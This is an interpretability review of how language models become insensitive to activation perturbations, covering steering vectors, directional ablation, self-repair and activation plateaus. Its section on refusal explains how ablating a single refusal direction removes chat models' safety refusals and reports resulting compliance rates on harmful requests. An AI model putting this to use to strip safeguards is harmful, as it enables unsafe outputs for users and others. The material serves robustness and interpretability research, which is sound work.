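# How trained networks become insensitive to activation perturbations

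## What counts as insensitivity, and how to tell its causes apart

An activation perturbation changes a neural network's internal state while the network is running, without changing its weights. Someone adds a vector to a layer's activations, or removes a component from them, and the rest of the computation uses the altered state. Researchers use perturbations to find out which internal quantities drive a behaviour, and to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use perturbations to disable its safeguards. Some training methods include perturbations too. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well under worst-case changes to its hidden activations, and some fine-tuning runs add a fixed vector throughout. Models trained in these ways may barely respond to the perturbation, and so may some models trained without one.

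A network's failure to react to a perturbation is easy to observe but hard to explain. The activations may have grown so large that the added vector has little effect, or the behaviour may now depend on another part of the network. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the network will respond to the next perturbation. Telling them apart requires some background on how language models pass information from layer to layer.

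### The residual stream and its normalisation

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a prediction of the next token. For each token, the model keeps a running vector that starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part takes the running vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

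Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector inserted halfway through the network persists to the end unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, reading information and writing its negative, perhaps to free up space.

Layers do not read the stream raw. A normalisation layer first rescales it to a standard size. Many open models, the Llama and Qwen families among them, use the version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced under the name RMSNorm:

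RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

Here hᵢ is the i-th entry of the stream vector h, n is the number of entries, and γᵢ is a learned scale for that entry. In practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Multiplying h by a positive number c also multiplies RMS(h) by c, so the output stays the same. A layer's input therefore depends only on the stream's direction, not on its norm (its length).

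This has an exact consequence for a perturbation d. For any positive c,

RMSNorm(c·h + d) = RMSNorm(h + d/c)

If the activations double in length but keep their direction, a perturbation of the same length affects the next read as much as one half as long did before.

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

The simplest perturbation is addition. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They multiplied this difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream at that layer while the model processed a new prompt. A fixed vector used this way is called a steering vector. Adding it changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the steering strength. Later work usually averages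 the activations over many prompts on each side and subtracts one mean from the other, a method called difference in means. Because the vector is the same for every input, it works like an extra bias term, as Turner and colleagues note.

Directional ablation removes something instead:

h′ = h − r̂ r̂ᵀ h

Here r̂ is a unit vector, and the number r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along it. The formula subtracts r̂ multiplied by this number, so the size of the perturbation depends on the activation. If h has no component along r̂, ablation changes nothing, and the null result is not evidence about how the model uses the direction.

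The same operation can also be applied to the weights. Replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, and doing the same to any output biases, stops the network from writing along r̂. This has the same effect as ablation at run time.

### Refusal as the standard example

Refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, is the best-known behaviour that one such perturbation can switch off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They used separate validation prompts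 to pick, from these candidate vectors, the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little change to other behaviour. This vector is the model's refusal direction.

They then ablated the direction at all layers and all token positions while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before the ablation, but afterward they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The ablation did little harm to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, the weight version of the ablation changed scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) by at most 1.5 percentage points, though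 scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

In the same work, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench test set when its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) was present, and with 79.9% when it was absent. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it. Someone measuring insensitivity only with the system prompt in place could have taken the Llama model for a fairly robust one.

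Arditi and colleagues regard their work as an existence proof. Their procedure for finding the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger. The direction is still useful here because intervening on it clearly changes the model's behavior, which gives a baseline for comparison with a model that no longer responds to the same intervention.

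### Sensitivity to first order

To make "no longer responds" precise, cut the network at the layer of the perturbation. The early part f turns an input x into an activation h = f(x). The late part g turns h into the output, usually the logits, which are the raw scores for every possible next token. A perturbation d changes the output by g(h + d) − g(h), and for small d

g(h + d) − g(h) ≈ J d

J is the Jacobian of g at h, a matrix with one row per logit and one column per entry of h. Each number in J is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of h changes. The product J d approximates the change in the logits when d is added to h, with an error that grows with the square of the length of d. The network is sensitive to d at h if J d is large, and insensitive if J d is close to zero.

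Using the definition doesn't require computing J. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, estimates sensitivity by adding ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, running the rest of the network and dividing the change in the logits by the length of the vector. Steering vectors that visibly change behaviour are often much longer, so for them it is safer to measure g(h + d) − g(h) directly and use J to help interpret the result.

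The definition has limits in practice. J depends on h, and therefore on the prompt, which is one way to explain why a system prompt can make so much difference. Behaviour can also stay the same while the logits change considerably. For example, a refusal rate can stay at 100% as long as refusing remains the most likely reply. Finally, the definition describes one d at one layer, which does not match ablation at every layer. After a single addition, later layers can undo the change. Ablation at every layer removes whatever they write back along r̂, so they can only use other directions.

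### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The narrowest claim is that a model has become insensitive to the exact perturbation used in its training. In the notation above, J d is small for the training vector d. The model may still be sensitive to other vectors, because training with one fixed vector rewards any weight change that counteracts that vector, even if the change works for no other.

A stronger claim is that the model is insensitive to a re-derived vector, which the experimenter computes afresh from the model after training. An attacker with access to the weights would also re-derive the vector, so this test is usually more relevant to safety. The experimenter has to use the same recipe before and after training, including the same prompts and the same rule for choosing a layer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language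 Models*, found that different prompt formats can give vectors that point in quite different directions for the same behaviour, so a change of format between the two measurements would look like a change in the model.

The broadest claim covers every perturbation of the same size. It depends on the largest singular value of J, which is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses singular values to separate the directions in which a network amplifies a disturbance from those in which it damps one. Testing random vectors cannot establish the broadest claim. In a stream with 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically around 1/64, so a model could pass thousands of random trials and still have one direction that switches its refusals off. Supporting the claim requires a deliberate search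 for the worst vector, and even a search that finds no harmful vector may have been too weak.

The size of a perturbation also needs to be measured relative to the length of the activation. A vector of length 10 is a large perturbation to an activation of length 20 but a small one to an activation of length 500.

### Five mechanisms and their tests

Dilution is growth in the norm of the activations, which makes a perturbation of fixed size relatively smaller. Rescaling the perturbation in proportion to the norm tests for it. Suppose training raises the typical norm from 50 to 150 and a steering vector of length 10 stops working. If dilution is the only cause, the vector should recover its old effect at a length of about 30. Recovery only at a much greater length is weak evidence of dilution, since a long enough vector will disrupt almost any model. Dilution also weakens random vectors as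 much as it weakens the steering vector. It does not protect against directional ablation when the whole activation grows in proportion, because the component that ablation removes grows too.

Redundancy means that several directions or components can each produce the behaviour alone, so removing one has no visible effect while the others remain. To test for it, experimenters ablate the directions one at a time and then together. Small individual effects and a large joint effect suggest redundancy. Ablating the same number of random directions together is a useful control, because removing more of the activation does more damage even without redundancy.

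With relocation, a feature comes to be carried by different neurons, layers or directions, so the old vector points to a place the network no longer uses. The test is to compare the effects of the old vector with those of a re-derived one at the same relative size. If the feature has relocated, the old vector should fail and the new one should work. A low cosine between the two is not enough evidence, because vectors at a wide angle can still have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that J maps some directions to zero, and that adding any of these to a steering vector leaves its first-order effect unchanged.

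In downstream correction, later layers undo or absorb the perturbation. The first step in detecting it is to run the model with and without the perturbation and compare the two streams layer by layer. If the difference shrinks along d, some layer has written an opposing change to the stream. The second step is to freeze the later parts by replacing their outputs with those from the unperturbed run. If the perturbation then affects the model's output more than it did when those parts ran freely, they were compensating for it. Under plain redundancy, freezing them would make little difference because they would have nothing to compensate for.

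An opposing shift is a change in the weights that moves activations against a perturbation applied throughout training. Since a steering vector d acts like a constant bias, the early part of the network can learn to produce roughly f(x) − d instead of f(x). Adding the vector then roughly restores f(x), so the late part behaves as before. Running the trained model with and without the vector reveals this shift. Its behaviour looks normal with the vector on, but with the vector off it behaves like the original model steered in the opposite direction. This model is still sensitive by the first-order definition, because g(h + d) − g(h) may be as large as ever. It seems insensitive only when the steered trained model is compared with the unsteered original.

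The mechanisms also differ in which of the three claims they would support, as the following table sets out.

| Mechanism | Old vector | Re-derived vector | Random vector of the old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Weaker | Weaker at the old length | Weaker |
| Redundancy | Little effect if removed alone | Little effect unless it covers all the carriers | As before training |
| Relocation | Little effect | Works | As before training |
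| Downstream correction | Fades over later layers | Fades if the correction extends to it | Fades only if the correction is general |
| Opposing shift | Large effect, which restores normal behaviour | Works, and resembles the old vector | As before training |

The resemblance in the last row occurs because a constant shift moves the means for harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, so taking the difference in means removes the shift.

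One model can show several of these mechanisms at once, so the order of the tests matters. Switching the vector on and off comes first because this shows whether there is any insensitivity to explain. Rescaling comes next because, if the norm has grown and the experimenter keeps the old length, a re-derived vector can fail through dilution alone, and the experimenter can miss that the feature has moved.

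## How later layers make up for a removed component

Language models withstand some perturbations well without being trained to. When part of a model is removed, the answer often suffers much less than the size of that part's contribution would suggest, because the rest of the network makes up some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. A training method meant to make models robust therefore has to be judged by how much more the model withstands than it did before.

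In most research on self-repair, experimenters ablate components instead of directions. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. An experimenter can replace the output of one head, or of a whole attention or MLP part.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let the later layers run on the changed activations.

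The ablation experiment replaced the layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on a different prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such prompts. This method, called resample ablation, inserts values the network actually produces, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and on most prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. McGrath and colleagues then recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed far more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the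 mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

The late MLPs changed too. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed, these MLPs lowered the logit less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs erasing less rather than from other heads contributing more.

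Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in the smaller model GPT-2 Small in 2022, and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random activations during training, which could favor networks with backup components. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still strengthen it in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and so act as a "natural dropout".

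They also give a toy model that separates two ways for an output to survive an ablation. Let the output be y = x + f, where the component x normally equals the input u. In the first case, f = −x, so y is always zero, with or without x. In the second, f is zero while x is intact and equals u once x is removed, so y is always u. Ablating x alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because y stays the same in both. The network has a part that stays idle until x is removed only in the second case, since in the first f always cancels x and the ablation just happens not to affect the output.

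How self-repair works matters for the trained models in the rest of the report. If it is a mechanism that turns on when it detects damage, training under perturbations might teach a model to use it more widely. If it comes from fixed structure, the damage it can repair depends on where that structure is.

### Repair of single heads, and how noisy it is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and, for many experiments, a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. They defined

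self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average in every model family, but the repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual heads of Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens and found that the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, including one with a substantial direct effect, they saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the damage from ablation. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple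 rules.

An experimenter who tests a trained model on a few dozen prompts could therefore mistake an effect of the choice of prompts for a gain in robustness. To avoid this, the experimenter can run the original and the trained model on the same prompts with the same kind of ablation.

Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in those of later MLPs, and a remainder due to the final normalisation layer. They give an overall average only for normalisation, which made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that head mattered most. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they treat the average more as a sign that the effect exists than as a measurement. They sometimes describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different fraction.

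Within the MLPs, a few neurons often did much of the repairing. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons erased part of the head's effect in the intact model and erased less after the ablation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair contributes 0.3. Setting the head's output to zero also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. But the neurons involved changed with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

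### Repair through the normalisation scale

Normalisation makes up for part of the loss without a change in any head or neuron. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so rescaling the stream to its standard size leaves everything else in it larger than it would have been with the component present.

Suppose a head writes 1 unit along the direction of the correct answer and 3 units along an unrelated direction. The rest of the network writes 4 units along the answer direction and 6 along a third direction, and all three directions are at right angles. The table below gives the answer score, which is the component along the answer direction divided by the length of the stream. (RMSNorm would multiply all the scores by the same constant.)

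| Condition | Answer component | Length used | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head present | 5 | √70 ≈ 8.37 | 0.598 |
| Head removed, old length kept | 4 | 8.37 | 0.478 |
| Head removed, length recomputed | 4 | √52 ≈ 7.21 | 0.555 |

With the old length, removing the head costs 0.120. With the new length it costs 0.043, so normalisation has repaired about 64% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda's general formula for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation gives the same answer:

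Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and their ratio S/S′ is 1.160 here. The first term, which amplifies the existing score, is +0.096. The second, the enlarged loss of the head's own contribution, is −0.139, so the total is −0.043.

Most of the repair in this example comes from the 3 units unrelated to the answer. Without them, normalisation would repair only about a third of the loss. If the head had instead written −3 along the third direction, partly cancelling the rest of the stream, removing it would lengthen the stream, and normalisation would make the loss worse.

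In Pythia, attention and MLP parts in the same layer read the same input, so only the final normalisation follows a last-layer head, and any repair must come from its scaling factor. Rushing and Nanda found that, for one such head in Pythia-160M, this factor shrank on 91% of the most relevant tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Even a small decrease can matter, since a ratio of 1.02 between the old and new factors widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits. After zero ablation, the change in scale sometimes raised the correct logit above its original value.

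There is a limit to what this route can restore. A final RMSNorm multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor, so rescaling can make the model more confident but can't change which token ranks first. If an ablation has already made compliance the likeliest reply to a harmful request, the final normalisation will not bring refusal back. Normalisation inside the network is less restricted, because later layers compute nonlinear functions of what they read. Directional ablation always shortens a vector that has any component along the removed direction, so it too makes the next layer read the remaining components at a larger scale. (Dilution is the opposite case, in which the activations grow longer.)

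Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but after the normalisation result they now think that many cases could be side effects of pushing a network into states that did not occur in training. They also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a draft answer held in the stream. If one head fails to do its job, the cue for that job stays in the stream, where a later head with the same ability can act on it. In support of the hypothesis, they found heads whose contribution fell when their own output was added to their input. But they note that heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired, which counts against it.

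### A switch or a standing counterweight

An ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it can't show whether compensation switches on at some level of damage or grows steadily. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured the states in between. They had four instruction-tuned models judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, called doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much other units contributed to the verdict.

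A switch would show up as a flat line that starts to rise at some threshold. The measurements instead fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, E the unit's contribution, "own" the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ a fixed slope. Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit counteracted the core neurons even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the doses halfway between them fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

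The formula also shows how a unit can look like an idle spare. A unit with an "own" part of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes nothing at the normal dose of +1, so an experimenter would call it inactive. At dose 0 it contributes 2, as if it had just switched on, although its own part and slope have not changed. The same ambiguity affects *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which removes a model's main circuit for a task and looks for weak components that then become important. This method finds backups that tests on the intact model miss, but their weakness before the removal does not show that they were switched off.

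The response is linear only within the range of values the neurons normally take, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two figures are fractions of different quantities, and changing one or two neurons probably alters the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output.

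*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, weakened suppression and strengthened backups. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, copy-suppression heads, which normally push down the token the model is about to predict, did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. The net contribution of the backup heads grew. But cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads hardly changed the backups, so they seem to respond to a later effect of the removal rather than to the missing input itself. This rules out the simplest kind of damage detector, but is consistent with either a switch or a fixed slope that acts through other components.

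### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Counterweights are single neurons or heads, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that whole layers also oppose each other, even when nothing is ablated. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, with the opposition mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Contributions that neighbouring layers made to different tokens had cosines close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so −0.2 is far outside what chance would produce.

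Patrawala and colleagues call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. Models acquire it during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and kept growing stronger. It also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation layers differently, so normalisation alone does not explain it. The two model families without it, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout, which may be the reason. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, so this mechanism can't be the only source of self-repair.

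To test for cause and effect, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the contribution grew almost linearly as they amplified it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in early layers. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that a separate mechanism could be responsible at such extremes.

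They also computed the Jacobian of a single layer's contribution to the stream, took its symmetric part and looked at the directions that carried most of the previous layer's contribution. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near +0.5. The layer cancels a small addition along a direction with eigenvalue −1 by adding its opposite, and increases one along a direction with eigenvalue +0.5 by half. A steering vector could lie mainly along either kind of direction, so the mechanism does not protect against steering in general.

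The next layer responds to a perturbation here with the same rule it applies to nearly every token of ordinary text, and no part of that rule is specific to damage. The correction weakens once the previous layer's output exceeds about twice its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may explain why steering often needs very large coefficients, though they ran no steering experiments. If they are right, the next layer would counteract small steering vectors but let large ones through, which could resemble an activation plateau (a region where small changes barely affect the output).

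### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Damage can also come from the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences were all clean, but training used dropout at a rate of 0.1. They then replaced some numbers in new sequences with zeros or other wrong values, but never the last number shown. With zeros in 10% of the positions, the 10-layer model gave the right next number 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% at 30% and to 23% at 50%.

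To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran the model on a corrupted sequence and replaced activations at chosen positions with those from the clean run. In the first layer, a replacement at a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as one at a clean position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at clean positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift from corrupted to clean positions.

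In a head-ablation test, they checked whether the recovery depends on particular heads. In one layer at a time, they made some or all of the eight heads attend equally to every available position, so the heads could no longer favor some positions over others. With all eight heads altered, accuracy averaged over the ten layers was 95.3%, 65.0% and 22.5% at the three corruption rates, compared with 94.9%, 67.0% and 22.6% for the unaltered model. No single layer's attention was essential, because altering one indispensable layer would have lowered the first average to about 85%. The test does not show that attention is unnecessary, because it always left nine layers intact and the altered heads still passed on an average of earlier positions. Altering several layers together would show whether they can compensate for one another.

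The results are better explained by structure the models already have than by a response to damage. A regular sequence repeats its rule many times, so a model that draws on many positions can find the next number without repairing the wrong ones. In the pretrained models, a simple classifier could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers on. The models therefore contain the information that a damage-triggered response would need, but the experiments do not show that they use it. Garg and Beck extended the tolerance by fine-tuning the 10-layer model on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted. The corruption rate at which it still got half the answers right rose from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

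## Regions of activation space where small perturbations have almost no effect

Language models can compensate for lost components through self-repair, but they also tolerate changes to complete activations. An activation can move quite far from its original value before the output changes much, but beyond that point the output changes quickly. Researchers call the range where the output barely changes an activation plateau, and the set of activations that share a plateau a stable region. A steering vector too short to leave the plateau can seem to have no effect, although a slightly longer one would work.

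### Moving an activation step by step

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) ran 10-token passages of web text through GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries. They changed the last token's residual stream near the start of the network and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the new predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and increases as they become more different.

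In one version of the experiment they rotated the activation h through an angle θ without changing its length:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is the unit vector, perpendicular to h, that sets the direction of the rotation, and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. Since the norm stays constant, dilution cannot explain the result.

Rotating real activations in random directions barely changed the KL divergence until about 40°, where an activation has moved by 68% of its own length. When the rotations started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. The flat regions therefore surround states that the network actually produces.

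Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" and "in", the final activation of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For two prompts that were identical except that one ended with a cloud of "mist" and the other with a cloud of "dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar prompts fall in different regions.

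When the measurement was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the steepest part of the curve became steeper with model size and with training, whereas the curves of randomly initialised models were nearly straight. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo 7B show smooth transitions turning into sharp boundaries during training, and in some, regions also appear to split. The larger models therefore have flatter plateaus with more abrupt edges, so testing them at a single steering strength is less reliable.

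### Why superposition would require damping

One proposed reason for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the language of a text. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as

h = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₘφₘ

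where fₖ is 1 if feature k is present and 0 if it is absent, φₖ is the direction of that feature, and m is larger than the number of dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles to one another. A layer that reads feature k by projecting h onto φₖ therefore also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. If 100 features are active in a stream with 4,096 entries and their directions are random, the typical error is √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

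A single error of this size does little harm, but later layers compute new features from the noisy ones, and the errors can build up. Hänni and colleagues therefore include error-correction layers in their construction. They prove that a network of width d can then emulate sparse logical circuits of width roughly d^1.5 and of any polynomial depth. A threshold can correct errors. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for every reading below 0.5 completely removes an error of 0.16. The proof covers yes-or-no features in very wide networks. It shows that weights could do this, but leaves open whether those of trained language models do.

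Thresholds would also produce plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel reason that a random perturbation spreads over many features, changing each too little to cross its threshold. In GPT-2 Small, a random vector of length 1 typically shifts the reading of a given feature by 1/√768 ≈ 0.04. Even the most affected of 20,000 randomly oriented features would shift by only about 0.14, whereas a vector of length 1 along a feature's own direction shifts that feature by 1. A network that corrects errors this way should damp random directions much more than feature directions.

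Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they used directions towards other real activations as a substitute. Perturbations in these directions left the plateau earlier than perturbations in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The vector from an activation x to another activation y is y − x, so adding it also subtracts some of x, which has a large effect by itself. When they instead used differences between two unrelated activations, on about 2 million tokens, directions from real activations had almost the same effect as directions from random points with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its finding about directions, but the evidence for the plateaus does not depend on that finding.

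### A test with pure and mixed directions

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction again by comparing candidate feature directions with mixtures of them. They computed 33 contrastive directions by difference in means, using matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The concepts were 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages and 14 others, including gender, wealth and refusal.

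Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each, they recorded the angle at which the median change over 30 short prompts crossed a threshold. They set this threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive of the two pure directions. They then fitted the model

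R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ)

where R is the response to a perturbation v, the fᵢ are candidate feature directions, the weights wᵢ give the network's sensitivity to each, and F is a function of the total. The exponent p captures how much it matters that the perturbation is concentrated in one direction.

With p = 2, splitting a perturbation evenly between two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as putting all of it into one. The first-order approximation gives p = 2 because it makes the squared change in the output a quadratic form, ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv. A quadratic form has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot single out more feature directions than that. With p above 2, an even mixture must be larger than a pure perturbation by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to leave the plateau.

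The table gives the measured exponents and the extra size they imply for an even mixture. The candidates include contrastive directions, directions from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that breaks activations down into a few features from a long learned list), and directions optimised to change later activations as much as possible.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra size needed by an even mixture |
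|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Optimised for effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 1% |

The contrastive directions clearly differ from the controls, but the difference is small, and the interval for the optimised directions almost reaches 2. The averaged differences are the strictest control because they share the covariance of real activations and lack only a common concept.

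The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Across models, layers and measures of change, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. It fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions into random ones.

The exponents may be so low partly because the directions tested only approximate the true feature directions. In a toy network with known features, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. However, a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature, since the directions with the highest exponents in preliminary searches did not otherwise behave like features.

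Researchers still disagree about whether even small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 sparse features. According to one argument it reports, the network mostly exploits a shortcut in the task when trained with the usual squared-error loss. Training with a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more, did produce computation in superposition.

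### Explanations that do not need superposition

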